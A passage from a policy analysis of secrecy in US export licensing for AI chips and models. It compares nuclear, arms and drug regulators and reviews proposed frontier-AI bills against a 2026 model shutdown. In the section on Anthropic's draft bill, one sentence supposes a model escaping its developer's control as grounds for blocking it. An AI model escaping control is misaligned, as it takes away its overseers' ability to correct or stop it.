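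The June order stopped Americans from reading Fable's answers, at least indirectly, so it gives this argument some force. But officials were apparently worried about what hackers could do with the answers, not about any opinion in them. That may matter, because *Freedman* concerned censorship of a film's content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), about permits for rallies, the Court held that a licensing system that ignores content doesn't need all of *Freedman*'s procedures. It still needs adequate standards and effective court review, and ECRA's exemption from the APA makes that review hard to get.

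Courts often avoid the constitutional question. The Second Circuit (2020) dismissed as moot a challenge to the licensing of technical information about arms, because the plaintiff's planned activity didn't need a license. A judge could have resolved Legion's suit in a similar way by ruling that access wasn't an export.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them. That seems sensible, since a regime without those protections could collapse years later if a court decided that weights were speech. Mark and Scher expect a well-designed approval system to survive such a decision. First Amendment protections would not help the hospital that wants chips, because chips are not speech.

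### How much judges should defer

Officials know things that judges don't, such as how smugglers move servers through Southeast Asia. A judge reading a secret file without experience of the trade could easily mistake a real warning for gossip. Courts are also slow. DJI challenged a listing from January 2025, and the appeals court sent the case back for more work nineteen months later.

Courts have less reason to defer to officials' expertise when the dispute is about law. Intelligence analysts have no special insight into whether Congress meant "export" to include reading a chatbot's answer. Slow courts are a problem mainly if officials have to wait for a ruling before they can act. BIS can already keep a refusal in force during an appeal, and Congress could extend that rule to lawsuits.

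The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned government purchasing, not export licensing, but it shows how far judges can differ on this. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for the company, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Dent's *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes the view that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliating against critics.

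A month later, a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain on national security grounds (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

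The best argument for deference is that wrongly approving a sale can do far more harm than wrongly refusing one. Suppose that selling chips to a front company does fifty times as much harm as refusing an honest buyer. Officials should then refuse whenever the chance that the buyer is a front exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Those refusals would be correct even though many of the buyers would be honest. A judge who upheld a refusal only if the buyer was probably a front would overturn most of them and do a lot of harm.

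But the judge could ask whether the file supports the officials' estimate of the risk. If the 2 percent estimate came from a misread shipping record, the refusal has no basis even under a very cautious policy. The judge could also check whether officials were as cautious with similar buyers.

The threshold for refusal would be higher for an Ohio company with a weak lock on its server room. An inspector can return and a mistake is easier to reverse, so a wrong approval might do only four times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That would put the threshold at 20 percent, and officials would need considerably better evidence to refuse. If the company were training a model that could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, the threshold could fall below 2 percent again. The judge could leave the refusal in force while checking the evidence, which would keep the model offline until the court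 ruled.

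## How other licensing systems handle secrecy

BIS can cite trade secrets, intelligence sources and relations with other governments as reasons to keep licensing confidential. Regulators of uranium, weapons and drugs have to protect some or all of the same things, but the amount they publish varies widely. If one of them publishes what BIS withholds and little harm follows, BIS may be withholding it mostly out of habit.

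### Weapons-grade uranium for Belgium

American nuclear exports are the closest comparison. Two agencies license them under the Atomic Energy Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, licenses exports of nuclear material and equipment under 10 CFR Part 110. The Energy Department authorizes transfers of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance, such as reactor designs and training, under 10 CFR Part 810.

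The NRC posts every application for a specific export license online and asks for comments within 30 days, according to NRC's *Public Involvement in Export-Import Licensing*. The applicant gets a copy of the comments and, if appropriate, a chance to respond, under rules reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The NRC also publishes its correspondence with the applicant. It withholds information protected by an exemption, such as trade secrets and shipment security arrangements. In 2026 it even published a Federal Register notice when UniTech asked to change the name on an export license.

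In August 2019 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, applied to send 4.8 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to a Belgian institute that makes medical isotopes. The shipment was a little under a fifth of the amount that international inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. The trade publication ExchangeMonitor reports that the isotope companies Curium and NorthStar and the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative were among those who asked for a hearing. Alan Kuperman, a nonproliferation scholar at the University of Texas, also asked for one.

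The objectors could make a precise argument because they knew what the uranium was for. US law restricts such exports when the buyer could use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for weapons, and the objectors said the institute could switch to it. ExchangeMonitor reports that the NRC agreed the institute might soon be able to make one isotope, molybdenum-99, without weapons-grade material, but found that the regulatory process for another, iodine-131, would not finish before June 2022. In April 2020 the commissioners unanimously approved the export and refused all four hearing requests, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Approves License for Weapon-Grade Uranium Export* (2020).

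Openness had a drawback here because the objectors, Curium and NorthStar, sell isotopes and stood to gain if a competitor lost its supply. An AI chip license would attract the same kind of objection. AMD would have a strong incentive to tell BIS that Nvidia's customer looked suspicious, though such warnings might occasionally be correct.

It may also have caused delay, though it is hard to tell how much. In *Petition of Alan J. Kuperman for Leave to Intervene* (2021), the same scholar objected to an export of weapons-grade uranium to France, this time of up to 130 kilograms. He wanted an oral hearing and a smaller quantity (NRC, *Memorandum and Order*). The NRC refused the hearing in September 2023 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2023), two and a half years after he filed.

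None of these five petitions won a hearing. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, anyone can request a hearing, but the NRC considers whether it would serve the public interest and help the commissioners make the findings that the Atomic Energy Act requires. The public file is more useful to outsiders than the hearing procedure, because it lets them criticize a decision even when the NRC denies them a hearing.

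The NRC's independence has mattered more. In 1980 its commissioners unanimously refused to license fuel for a reactor at Tarapur in India, which had tested a nuclear explosive six years earlier and did not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. President Carter overruled them by executive order. The House voted to stop the export, but the Senate let it go ahead by two votes. Carter had to overrule the regulator in public and defend his decision to Congress. By contrast, when the departments disagree about a chip sale, they can take the dispute to the president without telling anyone outside the government.

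The NRC may soon change Part 110. It plans a final rule "to streamline the regulations" on exporting reactor equipment and materials, according to an NRC news release, and its schedule includes no comment period. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the rule for August 27 but had not marked it as completed as of September 1. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the NRC will keep the public notice of applications.

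### Nuclear know-how for Saudi Arabia

In late March 2019, Energy Secretary Rick Perry told Congress that he had approved Part 810 authorizations for Saudi Arabia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation* (2019). Good Morning America reported that Perry put the number at six, out of 37 he had signed for all countries since 2017. The department later counted seven. Perry wouldn't name the companies or describe what they could share.

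The Department of Energy's *Statement from DOE Press Secretary on Saudi Arabia* says that the companies considered the documents proprietary and that none of the documents covered enrichment or reprocessing, the technologies most useful for making a bomb. But officials had also prompted the requests for secrecy. In an email seen by Al-Monitor (2019), one wrote that the department tells companies they have the right to request it. Earlier authorizations had been available to read at the department's headquarters, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US approves secret nuclear power work for Saudi Arabia*, so the program had evidently worked with less secrecy.

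Lawmakers had trouble learning even the dates of the seven permissions. Senator Tim Kaine spent more than two months asking for them and got them only after the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee appealed to the department, according to Arms Control Today's *Saudi Nuclear Permissions Granted After Murder* (2019). The dates showed that Perry's department had granted two of the seven after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, a US resident, in October 2018. The dates were not trade secrets, and they mattered because they allowed people to ask whether the murder had affected the government's decisions.

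An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment (2019) thought the department had acted within its authority but had doubts about calling the authorizations "secret". The doubt is fair, because a document that a company has asked to keep private is different from one that officials have classified, although a member of the public who wants to read it will notice little difference.

| | Uranium for Belgium (Part 110) | Technology for Saudi Arabia (Part 810) |
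|---|---|---|
| Public before the decision | The exporter, buyer, quantity and purpose | Nothing about the applications |
| Public afterwards | A written order that answers the objections | The number of authorizations and, after pressure, some dates |
| Withheld | Trade secrets and security details | The companies and the technology |
| Who could object | Anyone, by comment or hearing request | Nobody outside the government had a formal route |
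| Cost | Competitors intervened, and the NRC had to answer them | Months of dispute with Congress, and suspicion of favoritism |

The more dangerous export was more public, so danger doesn't explain the difference in secrecy. Much of it comes from the agencies' different rules and habits. Some of the difference makes sense, because an authorization to share technology may describe the technology, while a uranium license mostly lists a weight and a destination. That would justify blacking out paragraphs about a reactor's design, but not the name of the company that designed it.

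For AI, chips resemble uranium and model weights resemble the know-how. Chip licensing could copy Part 110's public applications, but not at the same pace or scale. The NRC handles far fewer applications than BIS, and a 30-day comment period on every chip order would overwhelm the licensing staff. BIS could instead publish large orders after deciding them. For models, Part 810's public list of countries is more helpful. Companies can send most civilian nuclear technology to the listed countries without applying, and every government can see whether it is on the list.

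### British and European arms exports

Britain publishes its criteria for deciding applications to export arms and dual-use goods. The eight criteria cover matters such as human rights, regional stability and the risk that the buyer will pass the goods on. Under one of them, ministers must refuse a license if there is a clear risk that someone might use the items in a serious violation of the laws of war. This standard is broad, and exporters can't always predict the result. But because the government has publicly committed to it, others can ask whether it is keeping that commitment.

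Every three months the government publishes figures on the licenses it has granted and refused, by destination and type of goods, with values for most of them. It also publishes which criteria its refusals relied on, but it doesn't normally name the exporter or the buyer. The figures have a large gap, because an open license allows repeated shipments without a stated total value. BIS publishes some country-level figures too, but they don't show which criteria its refusals relied on.

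The member states of the European Union apply a similar set of eight criteria to arms, and the EU publishes yearly figures on approvals and refusals. A 2021 regulation also requires an annual public report on dual-use licensing. The states share details of individual refusals confidentially with each other. Some governments disclose more. The Dutch government, for example, informs parliament within two weeks when it approves certain large sales of complete weapons systems to countries outside its usual circle of allies.

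Published totals can reveal a company's business when it is the only large exporter. In January 2025 the Dutch government said it would leave most sales by ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, out of its published dual-use figures, apparently for this reason. An AI chip regime would have the same problem with Nvidia. Delaying the figures would be better than leaving the company out, because without it they are nearly useless for the goods people most want to ask about.

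The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, used the published criteria to take the government to court over arms sales to Saudi Arabia. A Saudi-led coalition had been bombing Yemen since March 2015, and by mid-2019 Britain had licensed at least £4.7 billion of arms to Saudi Arabia, according to official figures. CAAT argued that reports of air strikes on markets, hospitals and funerals showed a clear risk of further violations.

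CAAT lost in the High Court in 2017, after hearings that were partly closed. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled for it on one point. Officials had to judge whether the coalition would break the laws of war in future, but since early 2016 they had made no attempt to conclude whether it had broken them in the past. The judges found that irrational. They sent the decisions back to ministers, without banning the sales or deciding whether there was a clear risk.

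The government stopped granting new licenses for arms that the coalition might use in Yemen, but exports under existing licenses continued. In July 2020 it announced that it had reviewed the allegations, found that any violations were isolated incidents, and would resume licensing. CAAT sued again and lost in 2023, in a case that depended heavily on closed evidence.

So exporters lost about a year of new business, officials had to redo their work, and the eventual policy was much the same as before. But the government had been skipping a question its own test required it to consider, and probably no one could have proved this if the test had been secret. Correcting the mistake did not require naming any informant in public. In *Changji Esquel*, by contrast, American judges would not examine whether BIS had the facts its own rules required.

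Published criteria also let outsiders see when a government departs from them. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 licenses for Israel but exempted parts for the international F-35 fighter program, and ministers admitted that this departed from the criteria. The High Court upheld the exemption in 2025, leaving the choice largely to the government and Parliament.

CAAT had an advantage that a group worried about AI wouldn't have, because journalists and aid workers could photograph a bombed market and sometimes identify the weapon. If a data center in Malaysia trains a dangerous model or rents its chips to a military laboratory, there may be nothing to see from the street, so outsiders would depend more on what the regulator chose to publish. These arms criteria also concern what a foreign buyer might do, so they would need rewriting to apply to a model or a data center in Ohio.

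### Drug refusals in the United States

When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it can't approve a new drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems and, where possible, ways to fix them. For decades, the FDA treated these letters as confidential, so the public usually didn't see them.

Companies therefore chose what to reveal. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, about 14 percent, according to Josh Morrison's *An Incomplete Response* in Life Science Leader. Seven letters described higher death rates among patients taking the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned them.

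In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old refusal letters. In September it released 89 more and promised to publish future ones promptly. Readers could now check a company's account of a refusal against the agency's. The public can't do this for a refused chip license, or for Lutnick's order to Anthropic, where the company called the problem minor and officials called it grave.

Other developers also benefit from the letters because they can avoid repeating someone else's mistake. Scholars quoted in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) call non-approvals a source of regulatory knowledge. Published refusals would be at least as useful to data centers, many of which run similar equipment and probably have similar weaknesses.

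Companies have since objected to the policy. In April 2026 lawyers for an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing the letters. They argued that publication broke laws protecting confidential information and that the agency had failed to black out sensitive details in some of them, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). Another company, Capricor, complained that the FDA had published its letter without warning and had misread its data. The FDA paused the releases that month, then posted 14 more letters in July and confirmed that it had resumed, Fierce Biotech reports. The agency also proposed a rule to settle its authority to publish the letters.

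In October the FDA renewed its commitment in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). Six weeks later, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the agency had apparently stopped releasing complete response letters again.

The staff time needed for redaction may be a more lasting obstacle to publication than the risk of leaking trade secrets. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, favored publishing the letters but then decided against it. Morrison quotes his later explanation that the obstacle was the work of redacting them and "never industry objections". Hurried redaction can black out too little or too much. Some of the July letters had so much blacked out that whole sections were unreadable, according to PharmaVoice.

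Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns that companies also face legal risk, because shareholders can compare a company's statements with the letter and sue over the differences, though much of that risk falls on companies that gave investors a misleading account. Critics quoted in BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures* question whether helping investors is the FDA's job.

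An AI regulator could avoid some of this trouble by settling the legal authority first and showing each company the redacted letter before publishing it. The petitioners asked for a say in redactions, which seems reasonable as long as the company can't use it to block publication. BIS already writes reasons for most denials, so publishing them would add only the work of redaction.

An AI regulator would have to delay some letters that the FDA could publish at once, because a letter about a weakness in a model or a data center could help a criminal. Reading that a drug failed its trial doesn't help anyone hurt a patient. The FDA also has much better-established tests than an AI regulator would. Its practice is a much better model for the cloud company in Ohio than for the suspected front company in Singapore, where it offers little guidance because drug reviewers rarely rely on informants.

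### Refusals shared among suppliers

Governments that supply sensitive goods have a reason to tell each other when they refuse a sale. If the United States refuses to sell a machine to a suspected weapons program, the buyer will try Germany or Japan next. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 member governments that coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, including many kinds of chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members and does the same for nuclear exports.

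The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both publish their control lists and the general guidelines their members have agreed to apply, but members share individual refusals in confidence. Under Wassenaar's rules, a member that refuses to export a sensitive dual-use item to a non-member normally notifies the others within 30 to 60 days, naming the item, quantity, intended recipient and reason. Another member can still approve the same sale, but it must tell the others if it does so within three years of the refusal. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a member is expected to consult the government that refused before it approves essentially the same sale.

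Wassenaar's founding document treats the information members exchange, including notices of refused licences, as "privileged diplomatic communications". Members want this secrecy partly because a smuggler who knew which governments had refused it, and why, could change its story before applying to the next. A published notice could also alert a competitor to a potential customer. And a government may be willing to say privately, but not publicly, that it suspects a friendly country's state-owned company. If members expected their notices to leak, they would probably send fewer of them or leave out the useful parts.

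This argument for secrecy is stronger than most that BIS can make about an ordinary license, because governments share voluntarily and could stop. But it covers only the notice that one government sends to another, not the criteria, the totals, or what the refusing government tells its own applicant.

The nuclear group learned to make that distinction under pressure. It began in 1975, after India's nuclear test, with secret meetings of seven governments in London. It published its first guidelines in 1978 through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many developing countries saw it as a cartel. They had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a group they couldn't join was now deciding who would get it.

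In 1995 the treaty's members called for more transparency in nuclear export controls. The group responded by publishing an account of its origins, role and activities in 1997 and holding seminars open to non-members in Vienna that year and in New York in 1999. It still kept individual refusals secret. There is no obvious sign that this openness harmed the group, which has gained members since. But it didn't satisfy the critics, some of whom objected to the controls themselves as well as the secrecy. When the group exempted India from one of its main conditions in 2008, it negotiated the exemption in private and then published the decision.

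### What an AI supplier group would inherit

If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea formed a group to control advanced chips and the machines that make them, it could publish its control list and guidelines from the start, as the existing groups do. Copying those groups' confidential notices as well would create a danger for honest buyers that is easy to underestimate.

If each government, working alone, wrongly refused one honest data center in ten, and their mistakes were independent, three governments would all refuse the same honest data center only once in a thousand cases. If the second and third followed the first, all three would refuse it once in ten. The data center might assume that three governments had investigated it, when all three had relied on the same informant. It also couldn't ask for a correction, because it would never have seen the notice.

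The group could reduce this danger without naming sources. It could require the first government to give the buyer an unclassified summary before sharing the refusal, let each notice expire unless that government renewed it with new evidence, and have members withdraw a notice when the buyer won an appeal. It could also publish how many refusals its members shared and how many they later withdrew. If they never withdrew any, outsiders would have reason to ask whether members were reviewing the refusals they shared.

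The group would also face the old dispute about membership. None of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 belongs to Wassenaar, and only Brazil belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, belongs to neither. Singapore and Malaysia would have to enforce rules they had no part in writing, against buyers whose license refusals they might not know about. Johari, the Malaysian trade minister, has already made a similar complaint. Sending these countries notices about companies on their own territory would help them catch smugglers, but a corrupt official could warn the company.

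Requiring unanimity would also cause problems. Wassenaar works by consensus, and Russia is a member. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have found it hard to agree on significant new controls, and several have adopted matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology outside the arrangement. In an AI group with a similar rule, one government could block a transparency reform as easily as a new restriction, so the founders should include a publication requirement in the group's first agreement.

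Supplier groups were also designed for goods that few countries make and that have to cross a border. That description fits the most advanced chipmaking machines well and chips fairly well. It fits AI models badly, because anyone with a copy of the weights can make another, and Chinese developers already give capable models away. A refusal by four governments has little effect if the buyer can download a model from a fifth country.

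Supplier groups also do not deal with domestic buyers. If an American inspector found a flaw that let thieves copy models from a common type of server, confidential notices to other governments would not reach the companies running those servers. Those companies, in the United States and abroad, would need to know first. Aviation regulators already do something similar when they find a dangerous fault in one airliner. They publish a directive telling every operator of that type to fix it.

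## Whether export-control law could support a safety regime

BIS could make export licensing much more open by amending its own regulations. But only Congress could give it authority over most sales inside the United States, or give refused buyers a right to go to court.

### What BIS could change alone

BIS could start by publishing its reading of the military-intelligence rule and the criteria it apparently already applies, such as the reported limit of 75,000 Nvidia chips per Chinese buyer. ECRA doesn't prevent this or require BIS to consult the public first, so it might take only weeks.

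BIS could also amend its rule on denial notices so that it must tell applicants when it has left out a reason, summarize that reason without revealing the secret evidence, and answer any rebuttal.

With the Secretary's approval, BIS could publish the number of license applications it approved, refused and left pending each quarter, by country and type of chip. It could delay publishing any figures that would reveal one company's sales.

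BIS could make its is-informed letters expire after, say, 60 days unless it had published a rule for everyone or renewed the letter with reasons. Officials could probably accept this. BIS followed its August 2022 letter to Nvidia with a public rule in six weeks, and it withdrew its 2025 letters on chip-design software after about as long. The 2022 letters to makers of chipmaking tools might have needed renewing.

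Expiry dates have an advantage over the other repairs because they take effect without a court. After *Changji Esquel*, a judge probably wouldn't make BIS keep a promise to explain itself. But if a letter dated June 12 states that it ends on August 11, the company is no longer subject to its license requirement on August 12.

The reforms depend on what BIS's leaders want. A new under secretary could drop them, just as Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule by press release. Officials could also renew every letter with the same vague sentence.

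Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* calls for protections for AI developers, including a written explanation of any restriction, a way to get it lifted and an appeal to another government authority. The article describes these as minimum rights that companies already have under export controls. This overstates companies' rights, since the Bureau of Industry and Security can withhold its reasons on foreign policy grounds and appeals go to the bureau's own head.

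### What only Congress could change

Congress would have to change the law before refused applicants could get ordinary court review. It could narrow ECRA's exemption from the APA so that judges could review refusals involving buyers in the United States and allied countries, while keeping the exemption for buyers in countries under an arms embargo. It would also need to let judges read classified evidence, or officials might lose good cases because they couldn't show their best evidence.

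The confidentiality clause also needs an amendment, because a Secretary who favors openness can release old license records, but the next Secretary can stop releasing them. Congress could require BIS to publish the buyer, quantity and outcome of each large license two years after the decision, with exceptions for intelligence sources and open investigations.

The largest gap is the lack of authority over domestic sales. ECRA covers exports, reexports and "in-country transfers". The act defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country. If a California chipmaker sells 2,000 H200s to an Ohio cloud company and the chips stay in Ohio, ECRA normally doesn't require a license.

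BIS can act if the Ohio company is a front for smugglers, because its regulations prohibit selling an item with knowledge that someone is about to export it illegally. That prohibition doesn't help against an honest company with bad security. The deemed export rule doesn't help much either, because it doesn't cover the chips themselves, and it wouldn't apply at all to an Ohio company without foreign staff.

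The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control some activities of Americans wherever they are, including in the United States, if those activities relate to specific missiles, biological weapons and a few other dangers. The Bureau of Industry and Security could use this power against an Ohio company that helped a particular foreign weapons program. It would be hard to extend it to a company training a general model that might help a stranger make a pathogen.

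BIS might also try to regulate domestic buyers through their supplier. Its January 2026 rule already ties Nvidia's sales to China to the company's deliveries in the United States. BIS could make Nvidia's foreign licenses depend on whether Nvidia inspects its large American customers. Those customers would then face a licensing system run by a private company, on terms they might never see. BIS has shown no sign of planning this, but the test in *Changji Esquel* would make such a condition difficult to challenge.

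LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts the export regulations among the government's more promising existing tools. It also lists the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to require reports from domestic AI developers. But it concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The June 2026 order doesn't change that conclusion, since it affected Americans only because Anthropic couldn't check nationality.

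### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill on frontier models is H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of an earlier draft, without the sections on workforce, cybersecurity and research. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether their users are in the United States or abroad.

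Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerns routine disclosure. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum safety requirements, with public notice and comment. Developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending would have to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The largest would also have to hire a Commerce-licensed evaluator and publish its report within 30 days, explaining any redactions. Customers could therefore learn a good deal about a model's dangers before any emergency.

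Section 8, on emergencies, lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Because only the risk has to be present or impending, a model could apparently meet this test even if the disaster was years away.

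The Secretary begins with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there isn't time. The order must describe the danger, give its preliminary basis and state the conditions for lifting it. It takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding that includes the facts behind it and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.

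The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, whereas a refused exporter must show that BIS was wrong. But the Secretary makes the final decision and can choose who conducts the hearing.

For the hearing, the developer must get "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified evidence. The drafters did provide for secrecy elsewhere, by letting the Secretary redact published orders for national security and send Congress a classified annex. A court might therefore conclude that they meant the developer to see all the evidence, including classified evidence.

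Officials would almost certainly refuse to give an intercepted message to company lawyers without security clearances. They might argue that the President keeps constitutional control over classified information regardless of the bill. Or they might leave the message out and rely on weaker evidence, and so could lose a case they should have won. Congress could avoid this by allowing summaries of classified evidence, as federal law already does in criminal trials.

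The public would get less information than the developer. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. The Secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders, and if one expires, nothing has to be published. Four congressional committees receive each order within three days, and Section 8 has no equivalent of ECRA's limit on what committees may release.

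Judges can't review a provisional order until a final one follows it, so many short orders would never reach a judge. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions court review but not this restriction. The restriction doesn't apply to claims that Section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether a developer could use this exception to argue that a particular order was retaliation for criticizing the administration, though the rule in *Webster v. Doe* on constitutional claims would help the developer. The federal district court in Washington can set aside a final order as arbitrary or capricious.

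Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An export letter sent for that purpose would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But Lutnick's June letter cited military-intelligence use and gave no facts. Officials could send the same letter again and say they were worried about diversion, not catastrophe. The developer would then have to prove the officials' real reason. Congress could close this loophole by requiring officials to state the factual grounds for any export restriction on a model.

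### The kill switch bill, Rasser's agency and Anthropic's draft

Two other House members, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in proportion to the severity of the incident. Developers would also have to report incidents and keep forensic records.

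The sponsors presented the bill partly as a response to what happened in June, when Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". Their announcement details how the government could stop a model but doesn't mention a hearing or a court. The bill would also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would override any other law that might authorize an emergency restriction unless that law expressly refers to Section 8. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, Homeland Security might be unable to use the power the bill gives it.

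Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes an independent review agency with fixed leadership terms. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, mostly during the developer's own testing. It would spend up to 72 hours checking any claim of an urgent threat and then issue a temporary order. Outside experts would validate the claim, and the agency would publish its unclassified findings. It would have to issue a written determination within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

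The remedies would depend on the problem. A narrow jailbreak might need only a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability with weak safeguards could justify restricting access. Rasser also wants allied governments to recognize one another's security evaluations, so developers wouldn't have to repeat the same tests in each country. If Canada and the United States had shared such a system in June, officials in Ottawa might have been able to assess the danger themselves.

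A mandatory review before release is close to a license, and it needs staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser would use as the technical core, has about 30 people. Rasser cites an estimate that equipping it properly would cost about $84 million a year. Seventy-two hours seems achievable for checking a particular jailbreak on a model the agency has already tested, but much less so if the model is unfamiliar.

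In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model. The bill's damage thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

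Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, a judge would decide whether to block a model "without deference" to Commerce or outside evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves. Laboratories could also pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

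It is uncertain whether the draft would have prevented the June order. Politico reported that the draft bars every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. But Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that it doesn't replace export controls (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If Cimino is right, Commerce could still send another private letter without going before a judge.

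None of these proposals is law. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two committees on July 23. Saxena reported on September 17, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, a step toward Rasser's agency, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that would override state laws. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a separate bill.

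Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that AI legislation was still largely stalled at the end of November. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when bills from the current Congress expire and their sponsors have to start again.

These proposals also wouldn't change the position of chip buyers. A Toronto hospital or a Singapore data center that couldn't get H200s would still depend on BIS, while the Ohio cloud company would still need no license to buy them. Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act without making any part of chip licensing less secret.

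### The June 2026 shutdown under three laws

Suppose officials had the same worries about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12 but had to use the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. Suppose also that they changed their minds on the same dates, and that Anthropic asked for both a hearing and an end to the order on Monday, June 15. We can only guess how quickly a judge would have acted under Anthropic's draft.

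| Date | Export law, as it happened | FRONTIER Act | Court-first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic gets a letter without facts. Customers lose access, and the public hears of the order from Anthropic. | Anthropic gets the preliminary basis and the conditions for lifting the order. Customers and the public know only what it tells them. | Commerce files a petition, and Anthropic can probably read the case against it. Customers keep access unless a judge acts at once. |
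| June 15 | Officials publish nothing. | Congress must have the order and its basis by now. | A judge might hold a first hearing. The public can read any filings that aren't sealed. |
| June 16 | The public can read the leaked letter. | The Secretary still doesn't have to publish the order. | The judge might rule this week and give reasons. |
| June 23 | Legion, an Anthropic customer, sues to learn whether the order is lawful. | Legion probably can't get a court to review the order. | Legion could tell the judge how losing access would harm it. |
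| June 26 | Selected organizations regain Mythos 5. The public doesn't learn how officials chose them. | The Secretary must explain this partial lifting in writing and publish the explanation. | If the judge blocked the models, the parties could ask for a narrower order. |
| June 29 | Anthropic is still negotiating. | Anthropic must have an answer to its request to end the order, with reasons for any refusal. | The case continues if the judge hasn't ruled. |
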